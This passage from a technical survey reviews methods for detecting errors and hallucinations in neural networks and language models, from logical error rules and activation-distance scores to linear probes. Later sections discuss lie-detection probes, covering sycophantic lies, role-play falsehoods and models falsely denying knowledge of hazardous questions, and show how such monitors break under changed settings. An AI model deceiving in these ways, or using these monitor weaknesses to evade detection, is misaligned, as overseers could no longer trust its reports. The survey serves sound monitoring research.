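error_α(X) ← pred_α(X) ∧ (cond_1(X) ∨ … ∨ cond_m(X))

The rule flags an error if the model gives input X the label α and at least one of the listed conditions holds. In one example, a model labels pictures of cars by maker and by country. If it labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", a rule flags "Toyota" as an error. A condition can also be a sensor setting or another model's disagreement, so rules can combine several of the signals described so far. People propose the conditions, and an algorithm uses labelled data to choose which to include.

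A condition is error-detecting for a label if the model's precision on that label is no higher when the condition holds than it is overall. Precision, P, is the share of the model's α predictions that are right. Shakarian and colleagues prove how much it changes if the system discards every α prediction for which the condition holds:

new P − old P = K × (P(wrong | condition) − (1 − old P))

K is the share of α predictions that meet the condition divided by the share that don't. Suppose a model makes 100 such predictions and 80 are right. The condition holds for 20 of them, and 12 of those are wrong. Then K is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and precision rises by 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90. A direct count agrees, since removing those 20 leaves 80 predictions, of which 72 are right. The rule flags 12 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 right answers, so its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm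 rate is 10%.

The theorem doesn't assume that the condition and the errors are independent. It is an accounting identity, so it can't be used to predict which conditions will work. Under the definition, even a condition unrelated to the errors counts as error-detecting if precision is the same with and without it.

### When a condition transfers

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution-invariant over a set of distributions if it is error-detecting in each of them. This formalizes detector transfer, but it guarantees only the direction of the effect, not its size. Suppose the model from the example is used in a new place, where 50 of its 100 predictions are right, and the condition holds for 20 predictions, of which 11 are wrong. The condition is still error-detecting, because precision is 0.45 when it holds and 0.50 overall. But discarding those 20 predictions now raises precision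 only from 0.50 to 0.51, and loses nine right answers.

Unless there is some other reason to expect invariance, checking it requires labels from every distribution in the set. Shakarian and colleagues suggest that logical contradictions are clearly invariant. Wherever the model is used, a contradiction guarantees that at least one label is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one. If the country labels are unreliable on a new set of pictures, "Toyota" may be right every time it appears with "US". The rule that flags "Toyota" would then remove only right answers, even though the two labels still contradict each other.

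Correction is also limited because knowing that a prediction is wrong doesn't reveal the right label. Of the 20 flagged predictions in the example, 8 were right. Suppose that five of the other 12 were really β, four were γ and three were δ. Changing all 20 labels to β would leave 5 right instead of 8, even though most of the flags were justified. If the model had already made 100 β predictions, with 80 right, the relabelled cases would also lower β's precision from 0.80 to 85/120, or 0.71. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling can't raise β's precision unless the flagged cases are more likely to be β than the model's existing β predictions are.

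With a language model, the system can avoid this problem by prompting the model for a new answer instead of choosing another label. The equation-writing system mentioned earlier, from *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025), does this when its error-detecting rules raise an alarm. It writes a new prompt that contains the original problem, the first attempt, the conditions that attempt violated and suggestions for fixing it.

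### Conditions that predict false statements

Text has no obvious counterpart to rain. The conditions researchers have mainly tried are how rare a question's subject is, how ambiguous the question is and how long it is. For agents, untrusted text in the context is another condition, though it matters more for unsafe actions than for false statements.

The rarity of a subject can be a strong signal that a model will make a mistake about it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B complete factual sentences and grouped the subjects by their monthly Wikipedia page views. The model was wrong about 95% of the time in the least popular group and 48% in the most popular.

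Popular subjects also produced a different kind of error. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has often seen the two names together. To identify such errors, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from using its representation of the subject and measured how much its prediction changed. Errors that depended strongly on the subject made up 1% of answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular one. Flagging obscure subjects would miss these errors. Existing detectors based on confidence or activations also did poorly on them, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on LLaMA, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors.

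In newer models, the relationship between rarity and errors can reverse. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three groups of 200 entities that differed in popularity, measured by the number of statements about each entity in the database Wikidata. From the least to the most popular group, the precision of DeepSeek V3.2's statements rose from 0.374 to 0.480, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.690 to 0.622. GPT-5.4 also recalled more of the known facts about popular entities, so it may have been less cautious about them. Flagging statements about obscure entities would therefore select DeepSeek's less reliable statements but GPT-5.4's more reliable ones.

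The popularity of the model's answer can also indicate a mistake. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 45% when the model chose an obscure option and 3% when it chose a famous one, while its confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. Random guessing would normally score above 3%, so the famous option was probably seldom correct in these tests. Treating famous answers as likely mistakes might work much worse on ordinary questions.

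Page views only approximate how often something appeared in a model's training data. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short sequences of tokens from each question appeared in the RedPajama models' training text, which is public and contains 1.3 trillion tokens. These counts predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, but had no measurable relationship to errors on questions about a supplied passage. The average log-probability of the model's answer was a better predictor on every data set.

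Combining the counts with log-probability gave modest gains. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a small decision tree's accuracy at telling them apart rose from 77.3% to 78.1% for TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% for the passage questions. For the third data set it rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but results there varied a lot between runs, and a plain threshold on log-probability already reached 64.2%. The combined version also included the log-probability of the question, so the gains may not come entirely from the counts.

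In the largest study of ambiguity, *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o. They used a language model to mark each question's linguistic features, and classed the question as safe, borderline or risky according to how many of six paraphrases led to a hallucinated answer. A question that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of being in a riskier class. If 20% of specific questions were risky, about 37% of otherwise similar vague ones would be. Rare words made little difference, with an odds ratio of 1.10. Questions with a definite answer had a third of the odds of being in a riskier class compared with other questions.

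The direction of these effects stayed the same when Watson and colleagues left out one data set at a time, so no single data set produced them. This is a weaker test than checking whether the features can rank errors in the data set left out. Question length is a less dependable signal, because longer questions were slightly safer overall (odds ratio 0.81), but among open-ended questions the risk rose sharply with length. In *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA* (2025), hallucination rates peaked for questions of 10 to 30 tokens. An operator who doesn't know the type of task can't tell whether a long question is a warning sign.

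### How much the question alone can reveal

A feature of the question can predict errors without measuring what a particular model knows. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out that "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no factual answer for any model, and that guessing gets at least half of two-option questions right. A detector trained on a mixture of question types can do well by learning which types are easy. Seo and colleagues found that detectors that rely on such cues often fail on new kinds of data.

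*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) uses features of the question, such as the popularity of its entities, to decide whether a model should fetch documents before answering. This almost never scored better than the best fixed policy of always or never fetching. On one of six data sets, where fetching made the answers slightly worse, the popularity features led to fetching for 15% of questions, compared with 84% to 100% on the other five. The features seem to have indicated which data set a question came from more than whether the model would get it wrong.

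*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) suggests a limit on this approach. It tested 17 models on the same coding prompts and found that which prompt was used explained 34% of the variance in whether they hallucinated. A feature that depends only on the prompt can explain at most that much, unless the detector also accounts for which model is answering. Some prompts were still very informative. Those on which nearly every model hallucinated mentioned plausible-sounding software packages that didn't exist. A detector could look up the package name in a public registry, which would use information from outside both the model and the prompt.

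### Mahalanobis distance

Engineers can avoid having to name conditions by measuring distance in activation space. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, h, and the training inputs form a cloud of such lists with mean μ. An input far outside the cloud is unlike the training data, so the model may handle it badly. The cloud is usually wider in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

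distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A point 2 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is typical. A point 2 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 2²/0.5² = 16, which is very unusual, even though the two points are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance.

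The Mahalanobis distance is one of several density scores, which measure how densely the training data fill the region around an input. These scores are good at finding unfamiliar inputs, but those are often not the inputs a model gets wrong. Researchers have also used the Mahalanobis distance to monitor robot policies.

### Density scores on generated text

Density scores work well for language models that classify text, but early attempts to use them on generated text mostly failed. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested them in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) by discarding the most suspicious answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, discarding answers in a random order scores 0 and discarding them in a perfect order scores 1. Density methods that used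 one average activation vector per answer scored close to 0 or below on most of the eleven data sets.

Part of the problem is that language models have no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) notes that researchers can train an image classifier on one data set and use another as the unfamiliar data. A language model has already been trained on an enormous range of text, and it can answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next. Li and colleagues borrow a statistical procedure from the detection of unfamiliar images, but they apply it to scores that measure the spread of sampled answers, not distance from the training data.

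Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results with two changes. They computed a distance for every token at every layer and then averaged over the tokens, instead of measuring a single vector per answer. They also fitted the mean and covariance only to tokens from answers that had passed a correctness check. This selection raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two data sets, but the distance then measured how much an answer differs from earlier correct answers rather than from the training data.

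The final version uses labels a second time. A linear regression learns from graded answers how to weight the distances from different layers, and the most successful variants also include the probability of the whole answer. These results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Data set | Answer probability alone | Distances and probability, trained on the same data set | Distances and probability, trained on other data sets |
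|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |

The method transfers to language models, and the gains can be large when the detector is trained on the same data set it is tested on. When trained on other data sets, the detector did worse on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA than answer probability alone, which needs no labels. A more cautious way of combining the distances with answer probability did better, scoring 0.770 on MMLU and 0.644 on SciQ after training on other data sets. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA it scored within 0.01 of answer probability alone, so the distances added almost nothing there.

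### Two image detectors on language models

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two detectors of unfamiliar images to language models without any training. Both use the last layer, where each possible token c has a list of weights, w_c. The token's logit, z_c, is the dot product of these weights and the activations h, plus a constant called the bias.

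NCI measures how closely the activations point in the direction of the most likely token's weights, relative to the mean activations on the training data:

NCI = w_top · (h − μ) / |h − μ|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The mean μ is the only part of the formula that refers to the training data, and nobody outside the developer can compute it for most language models. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. The model in their main example, Llama-3.2-3B, has no biases in its last layer. If all its activations are zero, every logit is zero too, so the replacement for μ is simply zero. NCI then becomes the top logit divided by the length of the activation vector:

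NCI = z_top / |h|

fDBD measures how far the activations would have to move before another token became the most likely one. For each of k rival tokens, it divides the gap in logits by the distance between the two tokens' weights and by the length of the activation vector, and then averages:

fDBD = average of (z_top − z_c) / (|w_top − w_c| × |h|)

Suppose the top two logits are 20 and 17, their weight vectors are 1.5 apart, and the activation vector has length 10. With one rival, the score is 3/(1.5 × 10) = 0.2. Doubling the activation vector's length to 20 while keeping everything else the same would halve the score to 0.1 without changing the softmax probabilities.

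Liu and colleagues averaged these scores over all tokens in each response and tested the averages on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering each question.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.660 |
| NCI with μ estimated from CSQA training questions | 0.628 |
| NCI with μ = 0 | 0.661 |
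| fDBD, 1 rival token | 0.686 |
| fDBD, 1,000 rival tokens | 0.692 |
| fDBD, all tokens | 0.682 |

### Familiarity or a rescaled margin

These results suggest that the detectors work on language models because they measure the model's confidence, not how similar the input is to the training data. NCI did better with its training-data term set to zero than with the term estimated from real data, and with the estimate it did slightly worse than perplexity. The estimate came from a single set of questions, so the mean over the model's full training text might have worked better. But the version with the term set to zero uses no information about the training data beyond what is in the model's weights, and its AUROC was almost the same as that of maximum softmax probability.

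fDBD with one rival token is the logit margin divided by two lengths. This version accounts for 0.054 of the 0.060 by which the best version beat perplexity. Using 999 more rivals added only 0.006, which could easily be noise with about 1,200 questions.

Dividing by |h| could in principle add some information about familiarity, but it may push the score in the wrong direction. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B's activations for the subject were up to about 5% shorter when it made errors unconnected to the subject than when it was right. These errors were most common for obscure subjects. If the same were true of the last layer, dividing by |h| would make unfamiliar inputs look slightly safer.

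A rescaled margin can still be a useful detector. On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD had AUROCs of 0.657 on CSQA and 0.806 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 0.584 and 0.769 for perplexity. It added less than 3% to the generation time per token. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it beat the methods that compare several sampled answers. It did so on all three reasoning tests, though only by 0.772 to 0.762 on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

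Weak baselines account for part of the improvement. On several Qwen models, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, perhaps because of the same rounding problem that affected some image classifiers. Liu and colleagues did not include the most informative baseline, the plain logit margin averaged over tokens, so their results don't show whether the rescaling helps.

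## Probes that read correctness from internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which activations accompany wrong answers, whereas the Mahalanobis distance scores activations with a formula chosen in advance. Probes often work well on data similar to their training data. On other data, their performance ranges from almost unchanged to worse than chance, depending mainly on how the new errors differ from those in the training data.

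### Activation patterns in perception networks

Engineers began monitoring the inner layers of perception networks because the output probability can be high even when the input is nothing the network was trained to recognise. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures got a digit label with a probability of at least 0.95.

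An early monitor of this kind comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. It compares each new image with patterns stored from training:

1. After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they record which neurons in a late layer are on (above zero) and which are off.
2. They store these patterns separately for each class.
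3. At runtime, the monitor compares the new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It warns if every stored pattern differs from the new one in more than a set number of neurons.

Suppose a layer has five neurons and the stored patterns for "stop sign" are 10100 and 10110. A new image that the network labels "stop sign" produces the pattern 00110, which differs from the closest stored pattern, 10110, in one neuron. A monitor that requires an exact match warns about this image, but a monitor that allows a difference of one neuron doesn't.

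With no tolerance, the monitor for handwritten digits flagged 7.7% of test images, and 10.7% of those were errors. With a tolerance of two neurons, it flagged 0.6%, and 31.7% of those were errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of all the images, so raising the tolerance cut the share of errors the monitor caught from about 69% to 16%. It also cut the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 0.4%.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a simpler version, which stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron in training and warns when a new value falls outside that range. Both versions detect unfamiliar activations, but the model can still be right when its activations are unfamiliar. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 data sets with new classes,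 noise, sensor failures, distribution shifts and attacks. One monitor used the network's inputs, one its inner layers and one its outputs. None was more accurate than a monitor that raised alarms at random.

Later methods also learned from the network's mistakes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) stores patterns from both correct and incorrect classifications. ConfidNet, from *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), is closer still to a modern probe because it trains an extra network on the image classifier's activations. That network predicts the probability the classifier gives the true class, but the paper also tests a version that predicts whether the answer was right, as most probes for language models do.

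ConfidNet did not consistently beat softmax confidence in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, so results on perception tasks give little reason to expect much from probes. But a language model's activations may contain information about an answer's correctness that its token probabilities don't.

### How to build a probe

The usual recipe for a language model has four steps:

1. The experimenter has the model answer a set of questions and saves the activations from one layer at one token of each answer. This gives one list of numbers, h, per answer.
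2. Someone compares each answer with the right one and labels it 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Logistic regression finds a weight for each activation, w, and a constant, b, that best predict the labels.
4. The experimenter repeats this for other layers and chooses the one that works best on a separate batch of labelled answers.

The probe's estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong is:

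P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Suppose h has three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and b is −1. Then w · h is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6, and adding b gives 0.6. The probe estimates a 65% chance that the answer is wrong. At runtime the probe needs no labels and almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services usually don't offer.

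A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its score depends only on how far an activation vector lies along that direction. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of right answers from those of wrong answers. A more flexible classifier may add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks in 12 tests, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

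Steps 2 and 4 require labels, and setting a threshold usually does too. The number of labels matters because a large model has thousands of activations per layer. If there are fewer labelled answers than activations, many different directions can separate the right answers from the wrong ones in the training set, and these directions may rank new answers very differently.

### Which token and layer to read

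Azaria and Mitchell brought this approach to language models in 2023 with SAPLMA, a method that trains a small neural network on activations to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. The network may have learned something like "true and contains no negation".

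Early probes mostly used the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used a language model to find those tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on WinoBias (a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns) and on mathematics.

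| Score | Trivia | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probes usually worked best on middle to later layers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their advantage over the logits was smaller, with AUROCs of 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the logits on trivia, and 0.95 and 0.89 on mathematics.

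Probes don't always beat the model's own confidence. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, length-adjusted answer probability did better than a probe, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, answer probability scored 0.752 and the probe scored 0.671. These probes read the first few positions of the response instead of the position of the answer, and each had only about 400 training examples. But trivia was also where the logits came closest to the probe in the Mistral results, so the gain from a probe may be smallest on short factual answers.

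A probe at the last token of the question can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, this early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was much stronger in *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on eight models that answer questions about images. The mean AUROC was 0.873 at the last token of the question, compared with 0.694 for probes that used only the image features. However, the training and test questions came from the same mixture of six benchmarks, so a probe could score well partly by recognising which kinds of question are hard.

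### Probes that fail on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues tested probes on LLaMA-2-7B answers that were meant to follow a supplied text. A logistic-regression probe trained and tested on RAGTruth, a collection of question answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks, had an AUROC of 0.795, partly because error rates differed between the tasks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.514, compared with 0.552 for SAPLMA and 0.503 for a random forest.

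Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.446 and 0.560. But probes tested on the task they were trained on scored only 0.556 to 0.601, so there was little performance to lose. Orgad and colleagues started with much stronger probes and still found that they transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail when transfer fails. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but these probes barely beat chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lies, the model abandons its original answer to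 agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lies, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie.

A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of lie. The labels explain at least part of this. A probe that learned to flag true statements in the inverted set would also flag them in the other sets, where they count as honest, and so would score below 0.5. The result is therefore a poor measure of how much information about truth the probe contains, but it shows that a detector can rank true statements as more suspicious than false ones when the setting changes.

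von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar reversals with role-play. They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants, and false ones from the same models playing 15 characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most existing probes separated the two well. However, each false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The experimenters then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

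The experimenters also built tests in which a false answer has a property that true answers usually have. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and they compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives some AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| The probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
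|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus cases where the prompt demands the false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

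The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, scored perfectly on the compliance test, which is unsurprising because its training data included cases where the false answer follows the instruction. Its role-play result is better evidence because it was not trained on any of the characters, and it scored at least 0.900 on all three models tested. But removing known confounders doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the study's three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

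### Probes that keep working

In *HACK*, probes transferred between prompts with very little loss. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then changed the prompt by asking for accuracy, imitating a hesitant user, adding a story about a weak student with typing errors, or giving ordinary realistic instructions. Some answers became wrong. For example, when asked to be truthful, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

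When a probe trained to detect these errors under one prompt was tested under another, its performance dropped by less than 5%. The four prompts caused fairly different errors, with any two prompts sharing 29% to 47% of their combined errors. But every error was a wrong short answer to a trivia question that the model could answer correctly, so the experiment changed the wording around the question more than the kind of mistake.

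Probes can also transfer between types of error in tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 models on 750 tasks each and analysed probes for the models that got more than 80% of the calls right. The probes used the last token of each call. For most models, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80 across most layers, and the average was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

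The experimenters then trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as wrong data types and invented tools. The probes still had AUROCs above 0.75 on many models. Wrong values are the most useful errors to detect because ordinary software can't easily catch them. A call that books a table for five instead of four is still valid code. The test sets were small. A model with over 80% accuracy made fewer than 45 errors in its 225 test calls, and even fewer of any one type.

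Training on many kinds of falsehood at once also helps. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data sets, including both kinds of lie that the other probes had failed on, it worked about as well on each set as the best individual probe. The joint probe must take into account the user's request as well as literal truth, because true statements count as honest in most of the sets and as lies in the expectation-inverted one. One direction can therefore fit every kind of falsehood in the training data, but this result doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

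Lies left out of training provide a more direct test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers written by the models under study. Probes trained on all but one of several data sets averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on the set left out. That average excludes the hardest set, in which the model falsely denies knowing something. Pooled training can therefore produce a detector that transfers to some new kinds of lie.

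### Why some changes matter more than others

A probe uses whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, including properties unrelated to correctness. Suppose a probe adds 1 to an answer's error score if the answer is false and subtracts 1 if it is true. It also adds 2 if the answer breaks an instruction and subtracts 2 if it follows one. In training, the model is instructed to be honest, so false answers score 1 + 2 = 3 and true answers score −1 − 2 = −3. If a prompt instead asks the model to play a flat-earther, the false answer follows the instruction and scores 1 − 2 = −1. The true answer breaks the instruction and scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the probe rates it as more likely to be wrong than the false one.

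Changing the wording of a prompt usually doesn't change this second property. The *HACK* errors remained wrong trivia answers under every prompt, and the tool-call errors appeared among the same kinds of correct call. In the role-play and inverted tests, the property reversed, which explains why some AUROCs fell well below 0.5. If the property were absent from the new data, or unrelated to errors there, the AUROC would move closer to 0.5, as happened between RAGTruth and SQuAD.

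A threshold can fail even if the probe still ranks false answers above true ones. If following or breaking the instruction changed the score by only 0.5, false answers would score 1.5 in training and 0.5 under the flat-earther prompt. They would still rank above true answers, which would go from −1.5 to −0.5, but a threshold of 1 would catch every false answer in training and none under the flat-earther prompt. Al Zami and colleagues report that a probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B ranked false denials of knowledge well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

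Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts how well a probe will transfer. It compares the probe's weights, w_A, with those of a probe trained on the target data, w_B:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Suppose one probe is trained on a source data set and another on the target data. The correlation between their scores on the same target examples explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of data sets, compared with 56% for a similarity that ignores the covariance of the target activations. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the target's own probe was nearly perfect, so any probe that gave similar scores had to do well. Training the target's probe also requires the labels an operator would like to avoid needing.

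Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. An operator who updates a model therefore has to retest the probe, even if the model's tasks stay the same.

### When the probe and the output disagree

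The probes described so far estimate whether an answer is wrong. A probe can also predict the right answer, which an operator can compare with what the model wrote. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this with binding errors, in which a model mixes up facts given in the prompt.

Each prompt listed eight people or things with their tasks, such as "pilot: paint", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about the task of one of the eight. The experimenters drew new pairs for each prompt, using a pool of 25 tasks. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to identify the correct task, and tested it on 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

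When a model answered wrongly, its probe still identified the right task in a median of 29% of cases across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, and in 65% for the highest-scoring model. Guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe was usually wrong too, but a wrong probe can still reveal an error if its prediction differs from the model's output.

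The detector combines the probe's confidence with whether it agrees with the output:

score = confidence × 1 if they agree, or confidence × (−1) if they disagree

If the probe gives "sweep" a probability of 0.7 and the model writes "paint", the signed score is −0.7, which signals a likely error. The probe's confidence alone doesn't work, because the probe can be confidently right when the model is wrong. Confidence alone beat the model's logit margin by only 0.003 AUROC, while the signed score beat it by 0.079.

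The signed score also beat agreement among repeated answers by 0.065. It beat the entropy of the model's output by only 0.025 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078), so the probe may be no better than entropy, which needs no training. A separate replication on eight models had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.95, but its task was easier, with four pairs and no random tokens. The probes there were right on 47% to 80% of the failures.

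On six models, a frozen probe still outperformed the model's confidence when the experimenters changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of it, but the kind of error stayed the same, as in *HACK*. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, so that a probe can learn to recognise each one. An open question such as "Who wrote this letter?" has no such list.

When the probe disagrees with the model's answer, engineers can also correct some errors by shifting the activations towards the answer the probe predicts. This raised accuracy on the binding prompts by an average of 0.168 across eight models. Roy and colleagues corrected no errors when they shifted activations along a probe's direction on trivia questions. Their probe's direction separated right from wrong answers in general and didn't point to a particular answer. Some models may also not have known the answer,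 whereas the binding prompts always contained it.

### What a probe may be reading

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether it is a familiar fact that the model recalls from training, or whether the model is saying it to mislead someone. Lie-detection studies count a statement as the model's belief if the model consistently says the same thing when it has no reason to lie. These four properties often occur together, but the table gives a case for each pair in which one occurs without the other.

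| Possible readings | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Truth and belief | A model repeats a misconception from its training data. The statement is false but matches the model's belief. |
| Truth and recall | A model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The association is familiar, but the statement is false. |
| Truth and intent to deceive | A model makes a slip in arithmetic. The answer is false, but the model is not trying to mislead anyone. |
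| Belief and recall | A model correctly repeats a pairing that first appeared in the prompt. It has nothing to recall from training. |
| Belief and intent to deceive | A user asks a model to play a flat-earther. Its answer contradicts what it normally says but deceives nobody. |
| Recall and intent to deceive | Experimenters write "I do not know the answer" as a model's reply to an easy question. The model could recall the answer, but it did not choose to deny it. |

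Lie-detection studies often can't distinguish truth from belief. For example, von Klinski and colleagues removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so each false answer in their data also contradicted the model's belief. Their probe's AUROC of 0.976 shows that it can detect a falsehood when the model normally gives the right answer, but not that it would detect a sincere mistake, which is the error that matters most to someone asking a factual question.

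Cheang and colleagues found that existing detectors did poorly on false statements based on familiar associations, which is some evidence that they respond to recall. But recall can't explain the binding results, because the pairings were random and new. Ravulapalli and colleagues also kept the list of pairs the same and changed only which pair the question asked about. In most models the probe's prediction changed accordingly, so it was using the pairing and not just detecting which words were in the prompt.

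In the excluded set from Liars' Bench, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind, so a rule that flags any denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. To separate knowledge from the wording of a lie, Al Zami and colleagues isolated the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

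They first tried directions based on role-play, computed by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from those in deceptive roles. On the identical replies, the three main role-play directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen. The role-play directions had mostly responded to how a denial is worded.

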